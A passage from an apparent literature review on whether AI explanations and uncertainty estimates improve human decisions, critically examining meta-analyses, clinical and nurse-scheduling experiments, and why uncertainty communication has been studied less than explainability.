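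In Haag's larger sample, I² was 50 per cent for the same comparison. When Haag removed the five most unusual results, I² fell to 15 per cent and the average effect barely changed. Haag concludes that a few experimental conditions cause most of the disagreement. That may be right, but removing extreme results usually makes the rest look more alike, and the removed results may be the cases where an explanation helped or did harm.

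### Weaker studies report larger gains

Haag rated each of the 33 experiments in these articles with a standard checklist for bias in randomised trials. Some researchers had not reported how they assigned people to groups, and some had excluded participants after assigning them. Haag rated 17 experiments as having a low risk of bias, 12 as raising some concerns and four as having a high risk. The ratings were fairly lenient, since an experiment with no published analysis plan could count as low risk if it had no other problem.

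| Explanations compared with AI-only support | Difference | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| All experiments | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| Low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| High risk of bias | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 |
| All except high risk | 0.07 | −0.01 to 0.15 |
| Feature attributions | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 |
| Similar cases | 0.07 | −0.14 to 0.27 |
| Counterfactuals | −0.02 | −0.26 to 0.21 |

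Neither the low-risk result nor the result without the high-risk experiments is statistically significant. Haag infers that the real benefit is probably smaller than 0.09. That inference is reasonable, but the low-risk interval still includes 0.09, so the results don't prove that explanations add nothing. Only four experiments were high-risk, so their larger effect could also come from their tasks or participants.

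Publication bias could inflate the average too, if researchers leave small experiments with disappointing results unpublished. Haag used Egger's test, which tests whether less precise studies have larger effects, and found no sign of publication bias.

Feature attributions are the only type with a statistically significant benefit, but the differences between the three types could easily be due to chance (p = 0.49), so this doesn't show that attributions work better than the others. The categories are also broad. Haag grouped if-then rules, like those in Alufaisan and colleagues' experiment, with counterfactuals, and did not cover written reasons as a type.

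Haag suggests that the fit between an explanation and the task matters more than the type of explanation, but the analysis can't test this because Haag did not code fit. Haag also did not code whether people could use the explanation to check the AI's answer, so Fok and Weld's argument about verification remains untested on this larger sample.

The baseline also varies between experiments. In some, such as Bansal and colleagues' study, the "AI-only" group saw a confidence score next to the prediction, so the 0.09 estimate may understate what explanations add to a prediction shown alone.

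### Augmentation without synergy

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, covered a wider range of experiments. They included any experiment that reported how well people and the AI each did alone and how well they did together. They found 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, with 370 effects.

People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74), which is called augmentation. But they did worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23 (0.07 to 0.39), so on average there was no synergy. The first figure may be too high, because Egger's test suggested publication bias in favour of augmentation. The test found no such bias for synergy.

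Results differed most according to whether people or the AI were better at the task. The combination beat people alone by 0.46 where people were more accurate than the AI, but fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 where the AI was more accurate. An experiment by Cabrera and others shows both patterns with an AI that was right 73 per cent of the time. On fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 per cent of the time alone and 69 per cent with the AI, still below the AI alone. On photographs of birds, they were right 81 per cent of the time alone and 90 per cent with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

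Synergy also differed by type of task. It averaged −0.27 for decisions and 0.19 for creating content such as text or images, but the average for creative tasks came from only 34 effects and was not clearly different from zero.

### The advice to study both aids less

Explanations and confidence scores, by contrast, seemed to make no difference. The supplement to the paper gives these figures:

| Aid shown to people | Effects | Synergy | Augmentation |
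|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 228 | −0.21 (−0.41 to −0.01) | 0.65 |
| Explanation | 142 | −0.25 (−0.43 to −0.06) | 0.62 |
| No confidence score | 269 | −0.29 (−0.50 to −0.08) | 0.66 |
| Confidence score | 101 | −0.12 (−0.31 to 0.07) | 0.59 |

Vaccaro and colleagues conclude that researchers may wish to "de-emphasize this line of inquiry" and instead study the type of task, the relative skill of people and AI, and how the two divide the work.

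The estimates are too imprecise to support that advice on their own. Synergy was 0.17 higher with a confidence score than without one. If we treat the two groups of effects as independent, the interval for that difference is about −0.11 to 0.45, so the data are compatible with a substantial benefit. But the data don't support using scores either, since augmentation was slightly lower with them. For explanations, the same rough calculation gives a difference of −0.04, with an interval from −0.31 to 0.23. This comparison would almost certainly fail to detect an effect as small as Haag's 0.09.

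A second weakness is that Vaccaro and colleagues compared experiments that included an aid with others that didn't. Nobody assigned the aids to the experiments at random, and the experiments differed in many other ways. Haag compared groups within the same experiment, who did the same task with the same AI. In the invented example below, explanations raise synergy by 0.10 on every task, but researchers test them more often on tasks where the AI is the better partner.

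| | Synergy where the AI is better | Synergy where people are better | Share of effects where the AI is better | Average synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | −0.55 | 0.45 | 60% | −0.15 |
| Explanation | −0.45 | 0.55 | 80% | −0.25 |

The averages make explanations look harmful, even though explanations help everywhere. The real bias could go in either direction. Vaccaro and colleagues had preregistered explanations, but not confidence scores, as a factor to examine. According to Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information*, their first version covered only 25 papers, and a referee asked for a "correlational analysis" of what distinguished the studies with complementary performance. The analysis they added is correlational, so it can suggest causes but not establish them.

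The coding also recorded only whether an aid was present. Every group in Li and colleagues' experiment would count as having one, although people gained less from the AI's advice when its confidence was miscalibrated. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) presents a mathematical model of a person whose own confidence is perfectly calibrated. In the model, her accuracy with the AI depends partly on how well the AI's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones, so a less accurate AI can help her more if its confidence is more informative.

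The benefit of explanations also varies between experiments, so an average can be a poor guide to their effect in any one of them. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed two experiments to measure how much information the explanations contained that people weren't already using. In one, on detecting deceptive text, all three types of explanation reliably improved decisions. In the other, on judging whether a text was positive or negative, the explanations added little to what people could already judge for themselves, so only a small gain could be expected.

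Finally, an aid might work only in combination with something else, such as a particular kind of AI. Vaccaro and colleagues expect such interactions but had too few studies to detect them.

Their advice is more convincing for explanations than for confidence scores, because Haag's comparisons within experiments also point to a small average gain from explanations, and there is no comparable evidence for confidence scores. The factors they recommend instead are harder for a designer to change. For example, a hospital can choose whether to display a probability more easily than it can change whether its doctors are better than its model.

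### When users find out the right answer

The effect of explanations may depend on whether people get feedback, because a doctor can't learn which heat maps accompany the model's errors if nobody tells her when the model was wrong.

*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026; first released in December 2025, revised in August 2026) reanalyzes all 74 papers in Vaccaro and colleagues' analysis. It records whether participants had practice trials, how many cases they judged, how many sessions they attended and whether they were told the right answers during the main task. The typical experiment had one session of 30 cases with no practice and no feedback. Only ten papers included feedback, and they account for 98 of the 370 effects.

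| | Effects | Synergy |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations with feedback | 24 | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) |
| Explanations without feedback | 148 | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) |

The estimated difference is 0.60 (interval 0 to 0.94). When people saw no explanation, feedback made no clear difference. Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations increase synergy mainly when people can learn from feedback how reliable the AI is.

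This idea is plausible but has little support. None of the experiments randomly assigned feedback, as Berger and colleagues acknowledge. Nearly half of the 98 effects with feedback come from two papers, by Alufaisan and colleagues and by Bansal and colleagues. In Bansal and colleagues' tasks, people and the AI performed about equally well, which makes synergy more likely with or without feedback. Berger and colleagues repeated their analysis with each of the original moderators added in turn, and the direction of the result did not change. But those moderators record only whether the human or the AI was better, not by how much.

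The table also doesn't compare people who had both feedback and explanations with people who had feedback but no explanations. Both of those papers made that comparison with random assignment, and neither found that explanations significantly improved accuracy. The table also has 172 effects with explanations, while Vaccaro and colleagues' supplement has 142, and this discrepancy is unexplained.

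Following people as they learn would give better evidence. Berger and colleagues did this using public data on every case from three experiments. Only participants who had informative signals learned over time to follow an AI that was better than they were. To find out whether explanations can serve as such signals, researchers would have to vary explanations and feedback independently in the same experiment.

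### No average yet for uncertainty communication

No published meta-analysis appears to estimate what uncertainty communication alone adds to decisions made with AI. The closest is by Schemmer and colleagues, who counted confidence scores as a form of explanation. Two of their 11 comparisons with AI-only support tested the same prediction with and without a confidence score. One, from an experiment by Fügener and others on recognising dog breeds, gave an effect of 0.02 (−0.20 to 0.24). The other, from an experiment by Zhang and colleagues with nine participants in each group, gave −0.03 (−0.96 to 0.89). The weighted average of the two is also about 0.02, but the dog-breed experiment contributes about 95 per cent of the weight.

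A related meta-analysis, *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* (Dries, Schneider and colleagues, 2026), measured a different outcome, trust in whoever provided the information. It pooled 28 studies and found that communicating uncertainty had no overall effect on this trust. That should reassure designers who fear that admitting uncertainty will make users trust them less, but it doesn't show whether users make better decisions.

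Reviews of uncertainty communication in AI decision support describe the findings without calculating an average effect. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Based Decision Support Systems* calls the earlier results on reliance mixed, and cites an experiment in which confidence percentages had little effect on people who also knew the model's overall accuracy. *Investigating the Impact of Confidence Scores in AI-Based Decision Support Systems* (Markus, Daling and colleagues, 2025) calls for more studies based on practical work.

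A useful average would require experiments that randomly assign some people to see a prediction and others to see the same prediction with an uncertainty estimate. A third group with no AI would show how much room there was for improvement. Each report would need to give the spread of participants' scores as well as the averages (Haag excluded eight articles that didn't report the spread). It would also need to state how well calibrated the estimates were and how well they separated right predictions from wrong ones. Otherwise the average would mix the effects of informative estimates with those of misleading ones, like the estimates in Cau and Spano's loan experiment.

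*Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making* (Marusich and others, 2023) reports experiments with the groups needed to separate the effect of an uncertainty estimate from that of the prediction. In the first, people who saw the AI's prediction were much more accurate than people who didn't, and people who also saw its uncertainty were slightly more accurate still (p = 0.049). If the groups were of equal size, the reported statistics imply that the uncertainty estimate added about 0.27, with an interval from roughly 0.05 to 0.50. That is three times Haag's average for explanations, but it comes from one experiment, and the lower end of the interval is close to zero. A dozen experiments of this size would narrow the interval to about 0.07 on either side if the effect were the same in all of them, but more would be needed if it varied as much across experiments as Haag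 found for explanations.

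## Studies of professionals and of systems in use

Professionals might benefit more from explanations and uncertainty estimates than the crowd workers studied in most experiments so far. A radiologist knows which part of an X-ray matters for a diagnosis, so she could notice when a heat map highlights the wrong part. But she might benefit less, because she has firm opinions and little time to study a display.

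### Explanations of a biased model

Regulators have recommended explanations to limit the harm from faulty models. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested this idea on 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. The clinicians read short descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, which included test results and a chest X-ray, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was to be the cause.

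Each clinician judged two patients unaided and six with AI predictions. A standard model made the predictions for three of the six, and a model with a systematic bias made them for the other three. The researchers randomly assigned 226 of the clinicians to see image-based explanations as well. Clinicians were right 73.0 per cent of the time when unaided.

| What clinicians saw | Accuracy with the standard model | Accuracy with the biased model |
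|---|---|---|
| Prediction | 75.9% | 61.7% |
| Prediction and explanation | 77.4% | 63.9% |

The biased model lowered accuracy by 11.3 points, about four times as much as the standard model raised it. Explanations recovered only 2.3 points of that loss, with a 95 per cent interval from −2.7 to 7.2. They may therefore have undone more than half of the loss or made it slightly worse.

The explanations did reveal the bias. They highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Ordinary medical knowledge should have been enough to raise doubts, whereas in the earlier example of the ruler beside the mole, a doctor needed to know how rulers affected the model. We can't tell from the accuracy figures whether clinicians overlooked the highlighting or saw it and did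 not connect it with a wrong prediction.

A vignette experiment like this one can show that a display changed professionals' decisions, because the researchers assigned the displays at random. But it doesn't test how professionals would decide with their own patients, or after months with the same model. With only three patients to assess, these clinicians had little chance to learn where the biased model failed.

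### What specialists gain from a heat map

With the standard model, explanations added 1.5 points to the clinicians' accuracy. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans unaided, then with an AI's prediction, then with a heat map as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5 to 87.7 per cent with the prediction and to 88.5 per cent with the heat map, but the 0.8-point gain from the heat map was not statistically significant. In Chanda and colleagues' first experiment, with dermatology clinicians, the gain was similar, at 0.9 points. All three gains from explanations are close to the roughly one point that Haag's meta-analysis would predict, so medical training doesn't seem to make explanations much more useful.

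The evidence from medicine is also weaker than the number of papers suggests. The review rated only eight studies, 15.7 per cent of its total, as having a low risk of bias, and some of those eight did not test clinicians' decisions. One was a survey in which 97 clinicians said they trusted and understood heat maps. Another compared three types of explanation, but its 118 participants were not medical experts.

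Some favourable results come from study designs that nearly guarantee them. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit from explanations, but its authors acknowledge that all the advice in the experiment was correct. Any display that made participants agree with the advice more often would therefore have raised their accuracy, even a random heat map like Lai and Tan's.

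Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak (2024), in *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians' Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy*, found that additional information could reduce accuracy. They asked 28 American clinicians, 17 of them radiologists, to classify breast ultrasound images as healthy, benign or malignant. The clinicians judged ten images in each of five stages:

1. No AI.
2. The AI's label, which was right for about 81 per cent of images.
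3. The label and a probability for each of the three diagnoses.
4. The label, the probabilities and the suspected location of the tumour.
5. The same information, with separate areas for high and low confidence in the location.

Clinicians were right about 74 per cent of the time when they saw the label alone. Adding the probabilities made almost no difference to their accuracy, although clinicians thought the AI was less accurate when they saw the probabilities. Their accuracy was a statistically significant 7 points lower with the tumour's location than with the label alone. The last display had nearly the same effect, and clinicians also found it harder to understand and took longer over it.

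The experiment can't establish that the location caused the fall, because everyone went through the stages in the same order. Clinicians may have been tired by the fourth stage, or its images may have been harder. A fall of 7 points amounts to less than one image in ten, so one unusually difficult image could account for most of it.

### Radiologists who saw probabilities

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, tested probabilities on a larger scale, with 227 professional radiologists reading chest X-rays of past patients. The radiologists saw some X-rays alone, some with the patient's clinical history (such as the referring doctor's notes and laboratory results), some with an AI's probability that each of several conditions was present, and some with both. They gave their own probability for each condition and decided whether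 to recommend treatment or follow-up.

Most of these conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers took the average judgement of five experienced chest radiologists as the correct answer. The AI, an algorithm published in 2019, used only the X-ray, but it agreed with this standard more closely than 78 per cent of the participants did.

The participants took the AI's probabilities into account. Seeing them reduced the average gap between the participants' estimates and the AI's by 18 per cent. But it did not make their estimates more accurate on average, whereas seeing the clinical history reduced their average error by 4 per cent. The participants were about as accurate as the radiologists who had originally diagnosed the same patients, and paying some of them for accuracy made no significant difference, so the results were not simply due to people taking less care in an experiment.

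The average combines gains and losses in accuracy. Radiologists became more accurate when the AI gave a condition a probability near zero, and less accurate when the probability was in the middle of the range. The AI also made radiologists more accurate if they had been unsure without it, and less accurate if they had been confident that nothing was wrong.

A rational decision-maker would never do worse with more information, so Agarwal and colleagues looked for the mistakes that could explain this pattern. They estimated how strongly the radiologists weighed the AI's evidence against their own reading. In terms of odds, the best-fitting model is

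reported odds = (own odds)^0.88 × (strength of the AI's evidence)^0.26

The strength of the AI's evidence is the odds implied by its prediction, divided by the usual odds of the condition. If the AI's evidence were independent of the radiologist's, both exponents should be 1. The exponent of 0.26 means radiologists gave the AI's evidence much too little weight, which Agarwal and colleagues call automation neglect. The radiologists also treated the AI's evidence as if it were independent of their own, even though both came largely from the same X-ray.

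Suppose a condition affects 10 per cent of patients. A radiologist sees a faint shadow on an X-ray, decides that it is not evidence for or against the condition, and keeps the estimate at 10 per cent. The AI estimates 30 per cent because of the same shadow.

| How she uses the AI's 30 per cent | Her new estimate |
|---|---|
| She recognises that she has already considered the shadow | 10% |
| She treats the AI's evidence as independent, with a weight of 0.26 | 14% |
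| She treats the AI's evidence as independent, with full weight | 30% |

The table leaves her own odds unchanged, since 0.88 is close to 1. If she was right about the shadow, the AI's prediction adds nothing new, and any increase in her estimate is an error. Her reluctance to follow the AI limits the error, so advising her to trust it more would make this estimate worse. But if the AI had detected something she overlooked, the same reluctance would make her miss most of the benefit. The radiologists in the experiment made the error in the example, raising their estimates on average when the AI's probability was between 20 and 60 per cent, although the best use of both sources would have lowered them.

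Agarwal and colleagues conclude that a hospital should leave most cases either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who can't see its prediction. This conclusion assumes that radiologists will keep making mistakes when they combine the evidence. If they combined it correctly, many more cases should go to a radiologist who can see the AI's prediction.

No group saw the AI's label without a probability, so the experiment does not show that probabilities are worse than labels. It does cast doubt on the idea that a mid-range probability works as a warning. The radiologists read such a probability as weak evidence of disease when they should have relied on their own judgement. A designer could respond by hiding uncertain predictions or by trying to help users judge their own accuracy, as Ma and colleagues did with lay people. Agarwal and colleagues cite a 2026 analysis in which people with better-calibrated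 beliefs about their own accuracy gained more from the AI.

### Low confidence scores and slower diagnoses

Showing that a prediction is uncertain can also make professionals more cautious. In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025) examined how decisions varied with the AI's displayed confidence, in what appears to be the same group of 28 clinicians. The clinicians trusted the AI less, agreed with it less and took longer to decide when it displayed a confidence below 90 per cent than when it displayed only a label. Displaying a confidence of 90 per cent or more made no significant difference to any of these.

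The paper nevertheless concludes that high confidence led clinicians to rely too much on the AI and so reduced their accuracy. Its figures don't support this. The paper reports a fall of 1.5 points with high confidence as significant (p = 0.020) and a fall of 8.7 points with low confidence as not significant (p = 0.675). The two p-values were probably swapped. If we exchange them, both estimates have a standard error of just under 4 points, as expected from groups of similar size, and the significant fall is the one with low confidence.

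The display may not have caused that fall. An AI tends to be unsure about difficult images, and clinicians would be slower and less accurate on those images whatever the display showed.

### Ward managers who read the wrong part of the interval

*Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* reports an experiment at a hospital with 12 ward managers or assistant managers and four nurses. They used a prototype that forecast how many nurses a ward would need and how many staff would be absent over the next 30 days. One version showed each forecast as a line, a second added a shaded 95 per cent prediction interval around the line, and a third also showed how past forecasts had compared with what happened.

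The researchers asked participants to pick out particular days and scored their answers from 0 to 1, with 1 for naming all the right days and no wrong ones. For days that needed a change in staffing, the average score was 0.94 or higher with every version. For the days with the most or least uncertainty, the average was between 0.28 and 0.50. Participants often chose the day when the interval reached its highest point, not the day when it was widest. They mistook the expected number of nurses or absences for the amount of uncertainty. An information button explained that a wider area meant a less certain forecast, but participants still made the mistake after reading the explanation.

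Participants also rated their confidence in their decisions on a seven-point scale. The average fell from 5.00 with the line alone to 3.94 with the interval, a statistically significant difference. When they also saw past forecasts, it was 4.44, which was not significantly different from either of the other averages. Participants always saw this version last, so practice could explain the rise from 3.94.

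Researchers can discover a misreading that accuracy scores alone would not explain by listening to 16 people think aloud, but they can't estimate from so few how common it is among nurses in general. The paper notes that people in some earlier studies understood intervals without help. The researchers also drew the intervals by hand to suit the questions, so the experiment tested whether people could read the display, not whether real intervals would improve a schedule.

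### When lower confidence is useful

Showing uncertainty is partly meant to lower confidence. A manager who treats every forecast as exact is overconfident, and an interval should correct that. But her confidence should fall only on days when the forecast is uncertain, and she should be able to act on her doubt. One participant asked what to do with the uncertainty, and another suggested planning for extra staff as a buffer.

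Suppose the AI forecasts a need for six nurses on both Monday and Tuesday, and being one nurse short is three times as bad as having one too many. Under the expected-cost rule, the manager should aim for roughly the staffing level that has a 75 per cent chance of being enough. The results below use invented intervals and assume a bell-shaped spread of possible needs.

| | Forecast | 95 per cent interval | Nurses to schedule |
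|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 6 | 5 to 7 | 6 |
| Tuesday | 6 | 3 to 9 | 7 |

A manager who understands the interval adds one nurse on Tuesday and plans Monday as before. One who sees only the forecast line schedules six nurses on both days. One who mistakes the peak for uncertainty adds staff on the busiest day, even if that day's forecast is reliable. One who is only made uneasy by the interval may hesitate on both days or stop using the forecast.

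The fall in confidence at the hospital looks more like unease than better judgement. Participants rated their confidence once for each version, so the ratings can't show whether it fell more on uncertain days. But most participants could not identify those days, so they had little basis for being less confident on them in particular. Confidence also had no significant relationship with how well they answered the questions. There is no sign that the fall was useful, though it did not measurably harm their answers.

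### Explanations that people like but don't act on

The nurse-scheduling experiment also tested explanations, in a different function of the prototype. The AI proposed six changes to a shift plan, with or without a short reason such as "reduction of overstaffing". Participants accepted an average of 4.50 changes with reasons and 4.44 without, and were almost equally confident in both cases. In interviews, 11 of the 16 called the reasons meaningful or useful, and several said the reasons made them more willing to act on the advice.

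Eye tracking suggests that the reasons shifted participants' attention from the shift plan to the advice. The typical share of viewing time spent on the advice rose from 19 to 24 per cent, while the share spent on the plan fell from 71 to 64 per cent. The researchers think the reasons reassured people and replaced some of their own checking. In Warren and colleagues' fact-checking experiment, people with explanations also opened fewer documents. In the eye-tracking study, however, the reasons gave participants more text to read, which would by itself increase the share of time they spent on the advice.

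Nine participants also wanted explanations for the forecasts, including why some days were less certain than others. Designers could provide these, but the accepted changes give reason not to treat such requests as evidence that an explanation will affect decisions.

### Systems in use

Professionals already use AI outside experiments. About 65 per cent of the clinicians in Rezaeian and colleagues' 2024 experiment had used AI to help diagnose breast cancer, and about 60 per cent of Agarwal's participants had used it for radiology in general. There is much less evidence on what these systems display and how people respond.

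In a 2020 study, Bhatt and others interviewed organisations that used explanations and found that the main users were engineers, who needed them to debug models. People who acted on the predictions, or were affected by them, seldom saw the explanations. Anyone who uses a chatbot can now read reasons written by a language model, so the finding may no longer describe AI in general. Interviews like these can show why an organisation adopted explanations and who was meant to use them, but not whether the explanations improved anyone's decisions.

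The nurse-scheduling paper cites a field deployment by Shia and others, in which an AI system wrote complete shift plans for 156 nurses and used feature attributions to explain its workload predictions. Scheduling took much less time and produced fewer errors. Those gains came from the whole system, and most of them could come from automating the plans rather than from the explanations. Nurses who engaged more with the explanations were also more satisfied, but satisfied nurses may have been more willing to read them.

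Researchers could use computer logs to learn things they can't learn from short experiments, such as whether a doctor still opens the heat map after six months, or whether she slows down when the AI's confidence is low. Published records linking what each user saw to what she then did are hard to find.

Even complete logs would leave out many errors. Suppose a clinic's model labels 1,000 lesions benign. Doctors biopsy 200 of them anyway and find 16 melanomas. They don't biopsy the other 800, so the clinic doesn't know how many of those are melanomas.

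| Melanomas among the 800 patients sent home | Melanomas the model wrongly labelled benign | Share of those errors that doctors followed |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 24 | 33% |
| 24 | 40 | 60% |

The log would look the same in both cases, even though overreliance is nearly twice as high in one. Economists call this the selective labels problem, in which a decision determines whether anyone finds out if it was right. Agarwal and colleagues avoided it by having experts judge every patient, whatever the participants decided. A working clinic could instead randomly vary the display between doctors or weeks and follow every patient, including those sent home, long enough to find any missed melanomas. That could take years, and the clinic might replace the model in the meantime.

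## Why uncertainty communication has been studied less

Bhatt and colleagues wrote in 2021 that most research on algorithmic transparency had focused on explainability. This is true of experiments on AI advice, though the gap between the amount of research on explanations and on uncertainty estimates is smaller than one would expect from the number of papers on explainable AI. Outside AI, researchers in weather forecasting, aviation and chart design have tested uncertainty displays for decades.

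### How large the gap is

The survey by Lai and colleagues covers papers up to 2021 and lists what each paper showed its participants. The table below gives the number of papers that used each kind of display. One paper can appear in several rows.

| What participants saw about a prediction | Papers |
|---|---|
| Feature attribution | 30 |
| Similar cases | 11 |
| If-then rules | 7 |
| Counterfactuals | 6 |
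| Written reasons | 4 |
| Any explanation | 43 |
| Any uncertainty estimate | 14 |
| Both an explanation and an uncertainty estimate | 9 |

Three times as many papers showed an explanation as showed an uncertainty estimate, and feature attributions account for most of the difference. Twelve of the 14 papers with an uncertainty estimate used a confidence score, about as many as showed similar cases and twice as many as showed counterfactuals.

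Fewer than 14 of these papers tested the effect of uncertainty estimates, because some only showed them to participants. Bansal and colleagues' experiment, for example, is one of the 14, but everyone who had the AI's help saw the score, so it did not test the score's effect. Only one of the 14 papers dealt with uncertainty in forecasting a quantity, such as a price. Lai and colleagues also found little discussion of whether the estimates were reliable.

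The gap is narrower in the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which includes 142 effects for explanations and 101 for confidence scores. Bansal's experiment is in this meta-analysis too, so the same caution applies.

### More methods than tests on people

The explainability literature is large, but most of it is about methods. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025) found 18,254 papers on explainable AI from the previous decade and confirmed a human evaluation in only 128 of them, or 0.7 per cent. Of those 128, 13 did not report how many people took part.

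The true share is probably higher. The search picked out a paper only if its title or abstract had a word such as "user" just before a word such as "test", "evaluation" or "interview". The search terms did not include "study", so the search would have missed a paper that mentioned only a "user study". Suh and colleagues point out that even a tenfold undercount would leave the share at 7 per cent. They also cite a review by Nauta and others, in which one in five of 300 papers from leading conferences evaluated the method with users.

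The search could have missed many studies. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025), a review with a narrower subject, found 100 articles with 121 user studies of explanations in systems such as search engines and recommenders. Two thirds of the studies had fewer than 100 participants.

Research on estimating uncertainty has the same imbalance between methods and tests. *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Biosignal Applications* (de Jong, Sburlea and Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) reviews 53 papers on models that read signals such as heart traces and brain waves. *Artificial intelligence uncertainty quantification in radiotherapy applications* covers another 56, half of them about outlining organs and tumours on scans. These two areas of medicine alone have produced over 100 papers on estimating uncertainty. De Jong and colleagues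 conclude that promising methods exist, but that researchers still need to find out how people in a clinic would interact with them.

In their paper on conformal prediction, Hullman and colleagues urge researchers to design methods around what decision-makers need. They criticise the habit of putting provable guarantees first and using real decisions mainly as a source of data sets. Producing a proof or a benchmark score is also quicker than running a trial with doctors. But this is equally true for explanation methods, so it explains why there are few experiments on either aid, not why there are fewer on uncertainty than on explanations.

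### Uncertainty research under other names

Researchers in data visualisation have tested uncertainty displays far more often than the surveys of AI suggest. *In Pursuit of Error* (Hullman, Qiao and colleagues, 2018) covers 86 publications that evaluated such displays, six times the number in Lai and colleagues' table. Most do not involve AI advice, so a search for experiments on human-AI decisions would not find them.

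Their results apply only partly to AI, because someone who reads a temperature chart has no answer from a model to accept or reject. Researchers also tended to measure participants' accuracy more than the quality of their decisions, according to *In Pursuit of Error*. *Workshop on Quantification, Communication, and Interpretation of Uncertainty* (2020) describes many of these user studies as ad hoc, with no systematic choice of tasks or participants, and finds relatively few comprehensive studies of how a display affects people's final judgements.

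*Programming Prescience* (2026), a study of people who build forecasting bots, finds that earlier research on communicating forecasts focused on how to present uncertainty visually and how audiences interpret it. The builders had other concerns that better charts would not have addressed, such as whether their systems had become needlessly complex and how to test them without suitable data.

Some uncertainty research is also classified as research on explanations. *Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021), a survey of open problems, lists communicating uncertainty as a direction within explainable AI. Schemmer and colleagues treated confidence scores as a type of explanation in their meta-analysis. Counting papers by keyword or label can therefore make uncertainty look more neglected than it is.

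### Funding and law

Funding is a plausible cause of the remaining gap. From 2017 to 2021 the American defence research agency DARPA ran a programme called Explainable AI, which paid teams to develop explanation methods and test them on users. The programme must have directly added some experiments on explanations. It may also have led researchers outside the programme to study explanations, but this is inferred from timing, and growing interest in deep learning in the same years could have had the same effect. DARPA also addressed uncertainty in Competency-Aware Machine Learning, a programme announced in 2019 for systems that can judge and report how well they are likely to perform.

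European law gives developers a more explicit reason to work on explanations than on uncertainty estimates. The EU's 2016 data protection regulation requires "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions, and a non-binding recital mentions a right to an explanation. Article 86 of the 2024 AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on certain high-risk systems significantly affects them. The explanation must cover the main elements of the decision and the system's role in it.

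The AI Act also requires the instructions for a high-risk system to state its level of accuracy (Articles 13 and 15). It requires that the people who oversee the system can interpret its output and are aware of the risk of relying on it too much (Article 14). An uncertainty estimate could help with this oversight, but none of these articles expressly requires one for each prediction. A developer can meet the duty to state accuracy with a single figure for the whole system.

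The law's effect on research is again an inference. The AI Act came too late to influence the papers in Lai and colleagues' survey, but the debate over the 2016 regulation could have influenced them. The rights to an explanation belong to the person affected by a decision, such as someone refused a loan, so if the law had been the main influence, we would expect many experiments on refused applicants. Instead, most participants in experiments on AI advice take the role of the loan officer.

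Professional guidance may treat the two aids more equally. *PRIME 2.0*, a checklist for AI in heart imaging, calls for both explanations and estimates of uncertainty in a form that clinicians can interpret. It warns that people often underestimate the value of communicating uncertainty.

### A new method needs a test

The best-documented reason for the focus on explanations comes from Lai and colleagues, who attribute it partly to the surge in explainable AI, which gave researchers more techniques for generating explanations. They also criticize researchers for often choosing what to test by which techniques are available, when they should start from what users need. This is a judgement based on reading the papers, and a count can't prove it, but it is consistent with feature attributions ranking first in the table.

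The availability of explanations can't be the only reason they have been studied more, because confidence scores are even easier to obtain. Researchers who invent a way to explain predictions have something new to test, whereas they may see a confidence percentage as a standard part of the system. This is an inference, but some researchers do write about confidence this way. Suh and colleagues introduce their subject by calling accuracy and confidence "habitually used yet nondescript metrics" that give an incomplete picture of a model.

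The usual description of the problem encourages the same view. Zhang, An and colleagues counted the words that papers use to define explainable AI. "Understand" appeared 15 times, "transparency" eight times, "blackbox" four times and "inner workings" three times. None of the common words they list refers to uncertainty or confidence. A confidence percentage doesn't let anyone see inside the model, so it doesn't solve the problem as these definitions describe it. But it may solve much of the problem for a doctor who can't tell which predictions to trust.

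Researchers who define the problem in the first way will naturally use the score as a baseline for an explanation to beat, as Bansal and colleagues did. If many researchers do this, each experiment will add to what they know about explanations without adding to what they know about uncertainty.

### Estimates that could not be trusted

Researchers may also have avoided confidence scores because neural networks often produce bad ones. Lai and colleagues note that deep learning models tend to be overconfident. One of the best remedies is a deep ensemble, a set of networks trained in different ways whose disagreement is used as a sign of uncertainty. According to Bhatt and colleagues, ensembles stay well calibrated even when new cases differ from the training data, but they are among the most computationally demanding methods because every network has to be trained and run on each new case.

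Some uncertainty is even harder to estimate. *Expose Uncertainty, Instill Distrust, Avoid Explanations* (2021) argues that designers should always disclose uncertainty, but accepts that estimating it can be harder than the problem the AI was built to solve. The paper gives the example of a model that predicts share prices. The model's predictions became much less certain when the COVID-19 pandemic began, for a reason that past prices could not have revealed.

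Current methods also cannot reliably separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. De Jong and colleagues cite experiments in which estimates of the two rose and fell together, and they conclude that giving different advice for each is not yet feasible in classification.

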